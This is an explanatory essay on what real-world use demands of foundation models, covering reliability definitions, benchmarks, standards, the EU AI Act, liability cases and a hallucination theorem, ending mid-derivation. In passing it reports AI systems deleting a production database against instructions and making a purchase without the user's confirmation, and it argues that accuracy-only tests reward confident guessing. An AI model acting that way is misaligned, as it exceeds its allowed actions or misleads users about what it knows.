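# What real-world use demands of foundation models, and why the demands are hard to meet

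## Reliability, factuality, predictability and usability: what the words mean

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data, such as text and images from the web, and then adapt to many different tasks. Current chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents are built on such models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Much of the training needs no human labelling. Developers hide part of a text, often just the next word, adjust the model's internal numbers to make it better at filling the gap, and repeat this over an enormous body of text. Abilities such as summarising a contract or explaining a phone bill emerge from this training without anyone writing rules for them, and weaknesses that nobody expected emerge too. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" because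 the model is unfinished and serves as a common base for particular applications, each of which inherits its defects.

People rarely use a model on its own. They use a deployed system, which combines the model with its operator's instructions, the documents it retrieves, the tools it can call, filters on its input and output, an interface, and sometimes human reviewers. European law makes a similar distinction. Under *Recital 97* of the AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to count as an AI system. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the definitions often left the boundary vague. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training sets) plus the architecture (the design of the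 network that uses them), and the system as the model plus everything around it. The boundary can determine who is held responsible for a failure. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material, it blamed them rather than the underlying model because components of the app had led the model to produce the material.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a company's support assistant that reads the company's policy documents and a restricted summary of the customer's account. It answers billing questions and passes hard cases to staff, but it cannot change anything on the account. Suppose a customer gets the wrong explanation of a charge. The model may have misread a correct policy, the search step may have fetched last year's policy, or the operator's instructions may have been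 ambiguous. The customer cannot tell which of these happened and has no reason to care. The customer has to be able to trust the whole service, and a change to any part of it, even if the model stays the same, can make earlier test results obsolete.

### Reliability

Engineers defined reliability long before anyone built a language model. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions" (*reliability*, 2015).

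To apply this to the billing assistant, somebody first has to write down the required service. Zhao lets the operator decide whether handing an easy question to staff counts as a failure, but wants that settled in advance, along with which failures matter most. For this assistant, those might include materially wrong billing guidance, disclosure of private account information, or a false report that the problem is solved. Somebody also has to judge whether a given conversation contained such a failure. This failure judge may be a person, a rule or another model, and it will sometimes be wrong.

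A reliability claim also needs to specify the conditions of use, including which customers the assistant serves, in which languages and with which questions. Software engineers call the mix of requests, and how often each occurs, the operational profile. Finally, the claim needs to specify exposure, the amount of use it covers. Engineers may count exposure in hours, kilometres or operating cycles; for the assistant, a natural unit is the conversation. Exposure matters when reliability is expressed as a number. Electropedia's entry for reliability as a measure (2015) defines this number as the probability of performing as required over a stated interval. If each conversation has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of getting through 100 conversations without a failure is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰).

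Standards bodies define reliability in more than one way. *Trustworthiness* (2022), a joint vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, lists the engineering definition beside one from cybersecurity, a "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted the engineering definition in its risk framework, in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The engineering definition is more useful for deciding whether to put a system into service, because a reliability figure can be tested only if the conditions and exposure are stated.

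Capability, or what a system can do at all, is separate from reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure the reliability of AI agents along four dimensions and point out that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a less capable one can be very reliable within its limits. A pocket calculator is an extreme example of a limited but reliable system. A customer service assistant that resolves a dispute most of the staff can't may still misquote the late fee one time in twenty, and customers probably ask about the late fee more often than they raise such disputes.

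Safety and security differ from reliability, though they overlap with it. ISO/IEC define safety as the property that a system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment, and security as resistance to deliberate, unauthorised acts. An assistant whose clumsy answers make customers ask twice is unreliable but hardly dangerous. A fraudster who talks it into revealing a stranger's balance has breached its security and also caused the service to fail. Researchers disagree about whether safety is part of reliability. Zhao treats it as separate, while Rabanser and colleagues make it one of reliability's four dimensions, defined narrowly as how much harm failures do. They leave it out of their overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. On either view, an organisation has to examine its worst failures separately from its most frequent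 ones.

### Factuality, consistency, robustness and predictability

Factuality is the degree to which a model's statements about the world are true. It is narrower than reliability, because the assistant can quote every fee correctly and still fail to answer the customer's question. A hallucination is a plausible false statement or, where the operator has supplied documents, a statement that those documents do not support. Grounding, which means tying answers to documents, does not guarantee truth, since an assistant that faithfully quotes last year's price list is well grounded but wrong. Abstention, an answer such as "I don't know", contains no falsehood, but it may still count as a failure, depending on what the operator required.

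A consistent system gives the same result when someone repeats a request or rewords it without changing the meaning. An assistant should quote the same fee to two customers who have the same contract and ask the same question. If it quotes both of them the same wrong fee, it is still consistent.

Robustness concerns departures from normal conditions, such as when a customer writes in misspelled fragments, the account database times out, or the policy documents switch to another date format. ISO/IEC define it as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The drafters adapted this from an AI standard and sensibly weakened the original "any circumstances", a requirement no system could meet. Usage varies in borderline cases. Rabanser and colleagues count the handling of reworded inputs as robustness and reserve "consistency" for exactly repeated inputs.

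Predictability is the degree to which a user, or the model itself, can identify beforehand where the model will fail. The AI vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 describes it as a property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output" (definition collected in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* by the standards group ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3). Stakeholders can make such assumptions without foreseeing the exact wording of the output. In one example from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a client wants a marketing speech to be original, even surprising, but needs to foresee whether it will follow the outline, avoid offence and persuade its audience.

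### Usability

A system could be reliable, factual and predictable and still not be worth using. ISO 9241-11, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals with "effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a particular context. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which they reach those goals. Efficiency relates the results to the resources used, including time, effort and money. Satisfaction is how far people's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations.

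All of these are outcomes of use, and the standard explicitly states that usability is not an attribute of a product. It therefore can't be judged from the billing assistant alone. Suppose the assistant is right in 95 conversations out of 100, but customers have learned to distrust it and look up every fee themselves. They end up with the right fee, so effectiveness is high. Efficiency is worse than if they had gone straight to the price list, and satisfaction is probably lower too. ISO's definition of users also includes people who support a system or work with its output. A measure of efficiency should therefore include the time of the staff who take over hard cases, including the minutes they lose when a case arrives with a muddled summary.

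In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, unreliability was the most common concern about AI. That category included both errors and the burden of checking the AI's work.

### Two assistants that are right nine times in ten

Developers commonly report a model's quality as its average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Two billing assistants could each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly but fail in different ways. One, the patterned assistant, gets all 100 questions about mid-month plan changes wrong and every other question right. The other, the erratic assistant, makes 100 errors that can occur on any question.

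An operator who knows the pattern can send all plan-change questions to staff. The staff then answer 100 questions, and none of the assistant's errors reaches a customer. No such rule exists for the erratic assistant. If the staff check 100 of its answers at random, they will catch about 10 of the errors, and the other 90 or so will reach customers. To catch them all, the staff would have to check all 1,000 answers, and the company might then gain little from using the assistant.

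*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar example of six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same expected performance of 62.5%. Road curvature predicts one system's failures well, and fog predicts another's. Predicting the failures of two more requires both factors, and the last two show no simple pattern. A passenger using the first system can avoid winding roads. The paper argues that, all else being equal, the more predictable system is better.

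Predictable failure is valuable to an operator who knows the pattern and can send the affected questions elsewhere, but the erratic assistant can be more accurate in other settings. At a company where 40% of the questions concern plan changes, the patterned assistant would be right only 60% of the time, while the erratic assistant would still be right 90% of the time. If the erratic assistant's errors are independent from one attempt to the next, asking three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to about 97% on yes-or-no questions. Repeating a question wouldn't help the patterned assistant, which would give the same wrong answer each time.

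A real model's accuracy also depends on the mix of requests it receives. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. A user with four requests like the first set for every one like the second could expect about 84% of the answers to be right. If the proportions were reversed, about 62% would be right.

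An average score doesn't measure the other properties either. Rabanser and colleagues observe that agent benchmarks typically report one run of each task in a fixed environment. The score therefore doesn't show whether the agent would succeed if the task were repeated or reworded. It can also count a formatting slip the same as a deleted file. Customers usually don't take part, so efficiency and satisfaction aren't measured. The tasks are also often deliberately hard. Zhao compares this kind of testing to a driving lesson in which the instructor makes the learner repeat the difficult manoeuvres, which helps find weaknesses but gives a poor estimate of how often the learner will fail on ordinary roads.

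Benchmarks can still be evidence of reliability in real use if their tasks match that use. NIST recommends that accuracy measurements always come with test sets representative of real use. Evaluators can then use statistics to work out how many such tests they need to show that failures are rare enough.

### When nobody checks the output

How reliable a system has to be depends on whether a person checks its output before it takes effect. Programmers can read a coding assistant's suggestions before accepting them, and Rabanser and colleagues credit this check with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. In an unattended workflow, the output takes effect without a check. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable in an unattended workflow.

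A system must make fewer errors if no one reviews its answers. Suppose it drafts 1,000 answers and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of the errors lets 10 through. To match that without a reviewer, the system must cut its own error rate from 10% to 1%. Nine in ten is a generous assumption, perhaps very generous. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites warnings that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, and a reviewer who doesn't know where errors are likely has to check everything equally closely.

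Unchecked failures have already happened outside the laboratory. Rabanser and colleagues list an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database, the live data of a running service, despite instructions not to. OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City government chatbot, which only gave advice, told businesses to do things that were illegal.

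The billing assistant is closer to that chatbot than to the coding assistant. It cannot act on accounts, which rules out some of the worst failures. But no employee reads its answers before the customer does, and if it tells a customer that a mistaken charge is correct, the customer may pay it. Staff check only the cases that the assistant passes to them, and it must first identify those cases as hard.

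## What laws, engineering standards and professions require

Some reliability rules set exact failure rates, while others impose only a general duty of care. Engineers who certify aircraft work with failure probabilities as small as one in a billion per flight hour. The laws that apply to the company running the billing assistant set no comparable figure, though a court might still make the company pay for a wrong answer.

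### Safety engineering

Engineers often follow the standard IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), when they design emergency shutdowns for chemical plants or controls that stop a press before it crushes a hand. It grades safety functions by integrity level, from 1 to 4, and each level covers a range of probabilities of dangerous failure. For a function that operates only occasionally, on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 covers probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 per demand. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 covers 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. For functions in continuous use, engineers count dangerous failures per hour, and level 4 extends down to one failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The standard leaves it to committees in each industry to set the level for particular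 functions.

Under the IEC's standard, no manufacturer may claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety system. The drafters thought complex programmable systems could do no better. A plant that needs a lower risk has to add other protections, such as mechanical ones. Rabanser and colleagues instead present 10⁻⁵ as a ceiling that level 4 systems must stay under.

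A figure such as 10⁻⁹ is less reliable for software than it looks, because it is partly a claim about how carefully people built the software. Engineers can measure how often relays wear out by watching many of them. A programming mistake, however, is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Engineers call such failures systematic, and the IEC acknowledges that nobody can in general quantify their probability. The IEC still lets a manufacturer claim the target figure, provided it has met all the standard's requirements, including those for avoiding and controlling systematic faults.

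A language model's errors mostly come from its design and training, so they resemble programming mistakes more than failures of worn-out hardware. But the usual remedies for programming mistakes assume that engineers can specify what the software should do and inspect how it does it, which is hard when nobody wrote the rules that the model follows. An ISO and IEC series on functional safety and AI, TS 22440, was still under development in July 2026, according to the Luxembourg data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026).

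Aviation regulators grade failures by their consequences. In guidance for manufacturers, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration gives the average probability per flight hour that it considers acceptable for each grade:

- A minor failure, which might slightly increase the crew's workload, should have a probability of about 10⁻³ or less.
- For a major failure, which might injure passengers, the figure is 10⁻⁵.
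- For a hazardous failure, which might kill a small number of people, it is 10⁻⁷.
- For a catastrophic failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aeroplane, it is 10⁻⁹.

The last figure applies to each failure condition separately, though secondary accounts often present it as a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for the whole aeroplane. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the overall objective was to keep fatal accidents caused by aircraft systems below one in 10 million flight hours. The calculation assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause such an accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

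A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of flight, so no test programme could confirm the figure directly. Engineers calculate it instead, but the FAA generally considers a calculation insufficient by itself. For complex software, the agency also relies on development assurance, a disciplined process for catching errors in requirements, design and code.

Aircraft designers must also assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. An AI model whose wrong output could by itself crash an aeroplane would almost certainly break this rule, no matter how accurate it was. The designer would need something independent of the model to catch the error.

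At the other end of the scale, the FAA sets no probability requirement for failures that do not affect safety, such as a broken entertainment system. Most of the billing assistant's errors would fall into this group, since customers lose money and time but nobody is injured. An organisation that wants to limit such errors needs a standard from outside safety engineering.

### The EU AI Act

As is usual in European product law, the AI Act sets general requirements and leaves the detail to technical standards. Its reliability requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many that assess credit, screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. The billing assistant is probably not high-risk, but it could well be if the company used the same model to decide which customers deserve credit.

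Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms. Under Recital 74, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. An error rate may therefore be tolerable in a tool that sorts applications for a human reader but too high in one that rejects applicants automatically.

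In Article 15, "consistently" refers to performance over the life of the system, so the requirement covers a decline in accuracy after launch or after an update. Researchers usually use the word to mean giving the same answer to the same question, which Article 15 doesn't expressly require. As the article is worded, a system could give two identical applicants different answers and still comply, as long as its overall accuracy remained appropriate. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, might still prohibit this.

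Article 15's robustness provisions require systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Providers may use backups or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn in service, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become input for later operations. A separate paragraph covers attacks such as tampering with training data or crafting inputs to make the model produce errors.

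Providers must state the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a number, and the provider supplies it. The providers of the patterned assistant and the erratic assistant could both truthfully declare 90% accuracy, so a buyer would need to know where the errors occur to tell the two apart. The Act's separate transparency requirements may help, because they cover a system's limitations and the circumstances that could create risks.

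In a 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) expected that standards might be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It said the standards should instead contain criteria for providers to use in choosing metrics and thresholds, and in documenting the evidence that their choices are suitable.

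#### The missing standards

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Following it is voluntary, but Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) warn in *European AI Standards* that authorities may look less favourably on companies that try to prove compliance in another way.

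The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The work ran late, and the European Parliament and Council postponed the obligations in an amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its recitals attribute the unexpectedly heavy compliance burden to delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes the Act online.

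The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI embedded as a safety component in products that already have their own EU safety rules apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) also reports that legislators narrowed the term "safety component". A product feature that only assists users or improves performance won't automatically count as high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody.

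The rules are more lenient for systems already in use. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system that reaches the market before December 2027 comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified. Companies that build on foundation models often replace the underlying model, and each time they will have to work out whether the change counts as substantial.

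The first standard to support the Act was EN 18286, on quality management. The European standards bodies' announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), describes it as applying to providers in every sector. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. A quality management standard governs how an organisation works, such as how it defines and maintains its procedures, so a provider could follow it perfectly and still not know whether a 5% error rate is acceptable.

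The accuracy and robustness parts are much further behind. DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on the accuracy part on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and gives the same date for robustness. That left just under sixteen months before the first obligations apply. Kilian and colleagues cite a median of 28.5 months between a request for a European standard and its completion. If the accuracy part took that long from August, it would be finished in December 2028, after both deadlines. It could be quicker, since accuracy was already part of the 2023 request. If the standards are late again, the Commission can adopt its own specifications under certain conditions.

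### Voluntary frameworks

NIST's risk framework is voluntary and applies to AI of any kind. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: safety, protection of privacy, fairness (including control of harmful bias), security and resilience, transparency and accountability, workings and output that people can understand, and validity together with reliability. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others, which makes sense because an explanation of a wrong bill is not much use to the customer. NIST also recognises that the characteristics can conflict, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

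ISO/IEC 25059, first published in 2023, defines terms for describing the quality of AI systems. It adapts a general model of software quality, adding characteristics such as robustness, transparency and the ability of a person to intervene. AI systems, especially those built with machine learning, usually don't give correct results in every circumstance, so under the standard evaluators need to measure functional correctness, meaning how often the results are right. A buyer could use the standard as a checklist when writing a contract, but would have to add the minimum scores. In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed ISO/IEC 25059 as under development, which suggests that a revision is under way.

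### Medicine, banking and legal practice

Sector rules predate foundation models and are stricter than the voluntary frameworks because they are enforceable. Each also applies to a particular use, which makes failure easier to define.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its intended use is, for example, to diagnose or treat disease. The basic legal test is a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for that use. Manufacturers of many moderate-risk devices instead show that theirs is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Neither test sets a general accuracy figure. Each manufacturer reports performance figures in its own application, which might include how many tumours its software finds and how many false alarms it raises. The manufacturer can also agree on a change control plan with the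 FDA in advance, which sets out how it intends to update the model, how it will test the updates and what results they must achieve. This suits AI software better than a single approval of a fixed product, because developers keep retraining it.

US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from medical device regulation. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software. This condition protects patients only to the extent that doctors actually do the review, and a doctor with two minutes per patient may never do it, even if it is possible in principle.

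In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance for banks on the risk of loss from models that are wrong or misused. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers challenge them, compare predictions with actual outcomes, and continue monitoring after launch. The guidance also covered models bought from vendors. It set no maximum error rate. Its drafters had in mind models that produce quantitative estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A bank can eventually compare such an estimate with what happened, but a chatbot's advice has no equally obvious outcome to compare it with.

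Lawyers face the strictest demand, although no rule states it as an error rate. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions that ChatGPT invented and then stood by them when questioned. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, but lawyers have little discretion when it comes to citations. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite fictitious cases risk referral to their regulator and, in serious cases, proceedings for contempt of court.

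Lawyers are responsible for incorrect citations even if the research tool that produced them is usually accurate. If a tool gets 99 citations in 100 right, the lawyer still needs to check all 100, because they don't know which one is wrong. Fabricated citations have still continued to reach the courts.

### Liability for wrong answers

General liability law applies where no specific rule does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced fare afterwards. This was wrong, although the reply linked to a page with the correct policy. When the airline refused the refund, the passenger took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

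Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The link to the right policy didn't excuse the airline, because customers have no reason to think that one part of a website is more trustworthy than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger for negligent misrepresentation.

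The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal had no details of the technology behind the chatbot. Its reasoning would still closely fit a case in which a customer asks the billing assistant about the company's charges, relies on the answer and loses money. The standard is reasonable care, so an operator that tested the assistant thoroughly and corrected known errors would have a better defence than Air Canada did. A court would decide afterwards whether the testing had been enough.

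A later ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), went the other way. ChatGPT gave a journalist a false statement that a Georgia radio host had been accused of embezzlement, and the host sued. The court ruled for OpenAI, reasoning that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact, because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon established that the story was untrue. It also found no proof of negligence and no recoverable damages.

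The two cases involve different areas of law, so they don't contradict each other. They suggest that a warning protects the developer of a general-purpose chatbot better than it would a company that answers questions about its own prices. Nobody in *Walters* was harmed by acting on the false statement, whereas the airline's passenger had bought a ticket.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who is bound | What it requires | Does it give a number? |
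|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Makers of safety systems, where a law, contract or industry standard calls for it | Integrity level matched to the risk; controls on design faults | Yes, per demand or per hour |
| US aviation rules | Aircraft manufacturers | Rarer failures the worse the consequences; no catastrophe from a single failure | Yes, in FAA guidance: 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic condition |
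| AI Act, *Article 15* | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over the lifecycle | No, but the provider must declare its own |
| NIST risk framework | Nobody; voluntary | Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI | No |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it | A shared model of quality for AI systems | No |
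| US medical device law | Device manufacturers | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to an existing device | No general figure; evidence for each device |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Banks, through their supervisors | Independent validation and monitoring of models | No |
| Lawyers' duties | The lawyer who files the document | Reasonable inquiry, including checking that cited cases exist | No rate; a single fabricated citation can lead to sanctions |
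| Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | The business that gives the information | Reasonable care that the information is accurate | No |

### Why rules for generative models rarely name a number

A single legal minimum for foundation models' accuracy would be hard to defend. Accuracy depends on the mix of requests, so a rule requiring 80% would be meaningless without a fixed set of questions, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. The harm from an error also varies widely. An invented detail might improve a short story but could kill someone if it appeared in a dosage instruction.

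Even the FAA does not rely on probabilities when conditions vary too much. It exempts certain cabin safety equipment from its probability rules because so many things can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine how likely each scenario is. The FAA considers it acceptable to require particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability for this equipment instead.

Numerical thresholds can also go out of date. The JRC observes that many AI techniques move from the laboratory into products very quickly, and that existing international standards don't address many modern systems. A threshold agreed when drafting begins could be far too easy to meet by the time the standard is published or, worse, could rely on a benchmark that no longer distinguishes good systems from bad ones.

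But this flexibility largely burdens people who didn't choose the threshold. If each provider selects its own metric, a hospital or employer can't easily compare two products. The reference to the state of the art is also a problem, because if every available system gets one case in ten wrong, that error rate is the state of the art. A regulator could reply that the intended purpose matters too and that no available system is good enough for it, but without a number to cite, that would be a bold position to take against an entire industry.

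The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* argues that relying heavily on standards while letting providers assess their own systems risks shifting regulatory power to private actors. It calls for independent audits of high-risk systems. Kilian and colleagues report that large companies, often American technology and consulting firms, dominate the committees that write the standards. Smaller companies and civil society groups rarely have the staff to take part.

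Yet Kilian and colleagues, who interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI applications, favour thresholds for some high-risk requirements. They argue that a standard that sets the required result leaves companies free to find the cheapest or most inventive way to achieve it, while prescribing methods can hold back innovation. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and would probably gain from standards with thresholds, but the argument is sound, because a developer could reasonably prefer a clear target to a vague duty and a long list of procedures.

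The FAA sorts equipment failures by severity and limits the rate of each grade, instead of setting one limit for all of them. A standard for customer service assistants could do something similar, with a loose limit for clumsy answers, a tighter one for wrong prices and a very tight one for disclosing another customer's data. Its writers would first have to agree on what counts as each kind of failure and on a realistic mix of requests.

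Standards bodies have made more progress on this groundwork for images than for text. By July 2026 the European draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision had been through public consultation, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The corresponding international standard for language systems, ISO/IEC 23282, was still under development, so providers of high-risk language systems preparing for December 2027 have to choose their own metrics and thresholds now, and keep the evidence that those choices suit the intended use.

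## Why models state falsehoods from memory

Providers that must choose their own metric are likely to choose accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this choice helps explain why language models state falsehoods so confidently. The paper first circulated in 2025 and appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

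In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know. The Production Guild of Great Britain would have been a good answer. The researchers trace such errors to two stages of a model's development. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, makes some false statements almost unavoidable. Later training could remove them, but the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing.

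### From recognising true statements to producing them

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but has not yet been trained to be an assistant. A base model may state falsehoods because some of the text it learned from was false. Kalai and colleagues show that it would still make errors if every training text were true, because producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

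"Why Language Models Hallucinate" measures recognition with a hypothetical test of individual statements. Half are true and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are drawn at random from all the plausible false statements. The task is to label each statement valid or an error. Any language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. It labels a statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. A person's birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold there is 1/364.

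The error rates on the two tasks are then related as follows:

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is tiny when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures miscalibration, explained below.

The factor of 2 arises because each false statement the model classifies as valid adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error. The model classifies a statement as valid only if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it also generates the statement at least that often. In the test, false statements make up half the items, so each one accounts for only 1/(2|E|) of them.

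The model can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting true statements, by giving them probabilities below the threshold. If the model is calibrated, it gives the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in real text. The true ones together get very little probability, at most |V|/|E|, because they are few and each gets a low probability. The rest must go to false statements, which the model will then sometimes produce.

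Calibration here means that the model gives the statements above the threshold the same total probability as they have in real text, and δ is the gap between the two totals. This is a weaker property than the calibration of stated confidence. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the gap were large, training could easily improve the model's predictions by scaling all those probabilities up or down.

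A model that always outputs "I don't know" never produces a falsehood. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a model imitates real text very badly and its δ is large. A perfect copy of the true distribution would also make no errors, but no finite amount of text is enough to learn one.

### Facts that appear only once

Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a good model can recognise mistakes in them and rarely makes any. Birthdays don't, so if someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model can do no better than a coin toss at telling the right date from a wrong one. Doubling that 50% classification error gives a generation error of nearly 100%, as expected when a model has to pick one date out of 365.

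To turn this into an overall error rate, Kalai and colleagues need to know how often a question will concern a fact missing from the training text. They adapt Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance of seeing something new, which uses the share of observations that are of things seen exactly once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

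The full bound includes corrections. With a probability of at least 99%:

error ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The term with N can be much larger. With a million examples it subtracts almost 12 points, so a singleton rate of 20% gives a floor of less than 8% even if δ is zero. With 100 million examples the floor is about 18%, and with ten thousand there is no floor. The round figure of 20% therefore holds only for very large collections of facts, which models do train on.

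Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate, with 100 million examples, would be at most about 20.1%, so a better proof could not raise the lower bound on the error rate much.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that each answer is random and independent of the others, so nothing else in the text hints at it. It also assumes that the questions people ask have the same mix as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues concede that this last assumption is unrealistic and expect higher error rates where it fails. The independence assumption may make the estimate too high, because some facts can be guessed from others. Nothing about a person reveals their birthday, but a model that has read a thousand phone tariffs could make a decent guess at another company's late fee.

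The singleton rate is also a share of mentions, not of people. A celebrity whose birthday appears 1,000 times counts 1,000 times, and the error rate weights questions the same way. So someone who asks mostly about people known only from a single obituary should expect far more than 20% of the answers to be wrong. The billing assistant has a similar problem if it answers from memory, since its company's current prices may have appeared in the training text once or never. This is one reason operators supply documents.

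The proof of the singleton bound, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that answers absent from the training text cannot have influenced training. The proof can therefore treat the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training ended, so any model that names one of them correctly does so by luck.

#### Errors on facts that appear many times

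Models rarely get country capitals wrong, as the theory would suggest, because almost every capital appears many times in the training text. But they have often invented book and article references, and the singleton bound doesn't explain these errors, since publications usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the fault may lie in how a neural network stores such facts, because a simple database of titles built from the same text would be more reliable.

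They prove a separate bound for errors of this kind. If each question has exactly one right answer among at least C choices, then

error ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × the lowest classification error that this type of model can reach.

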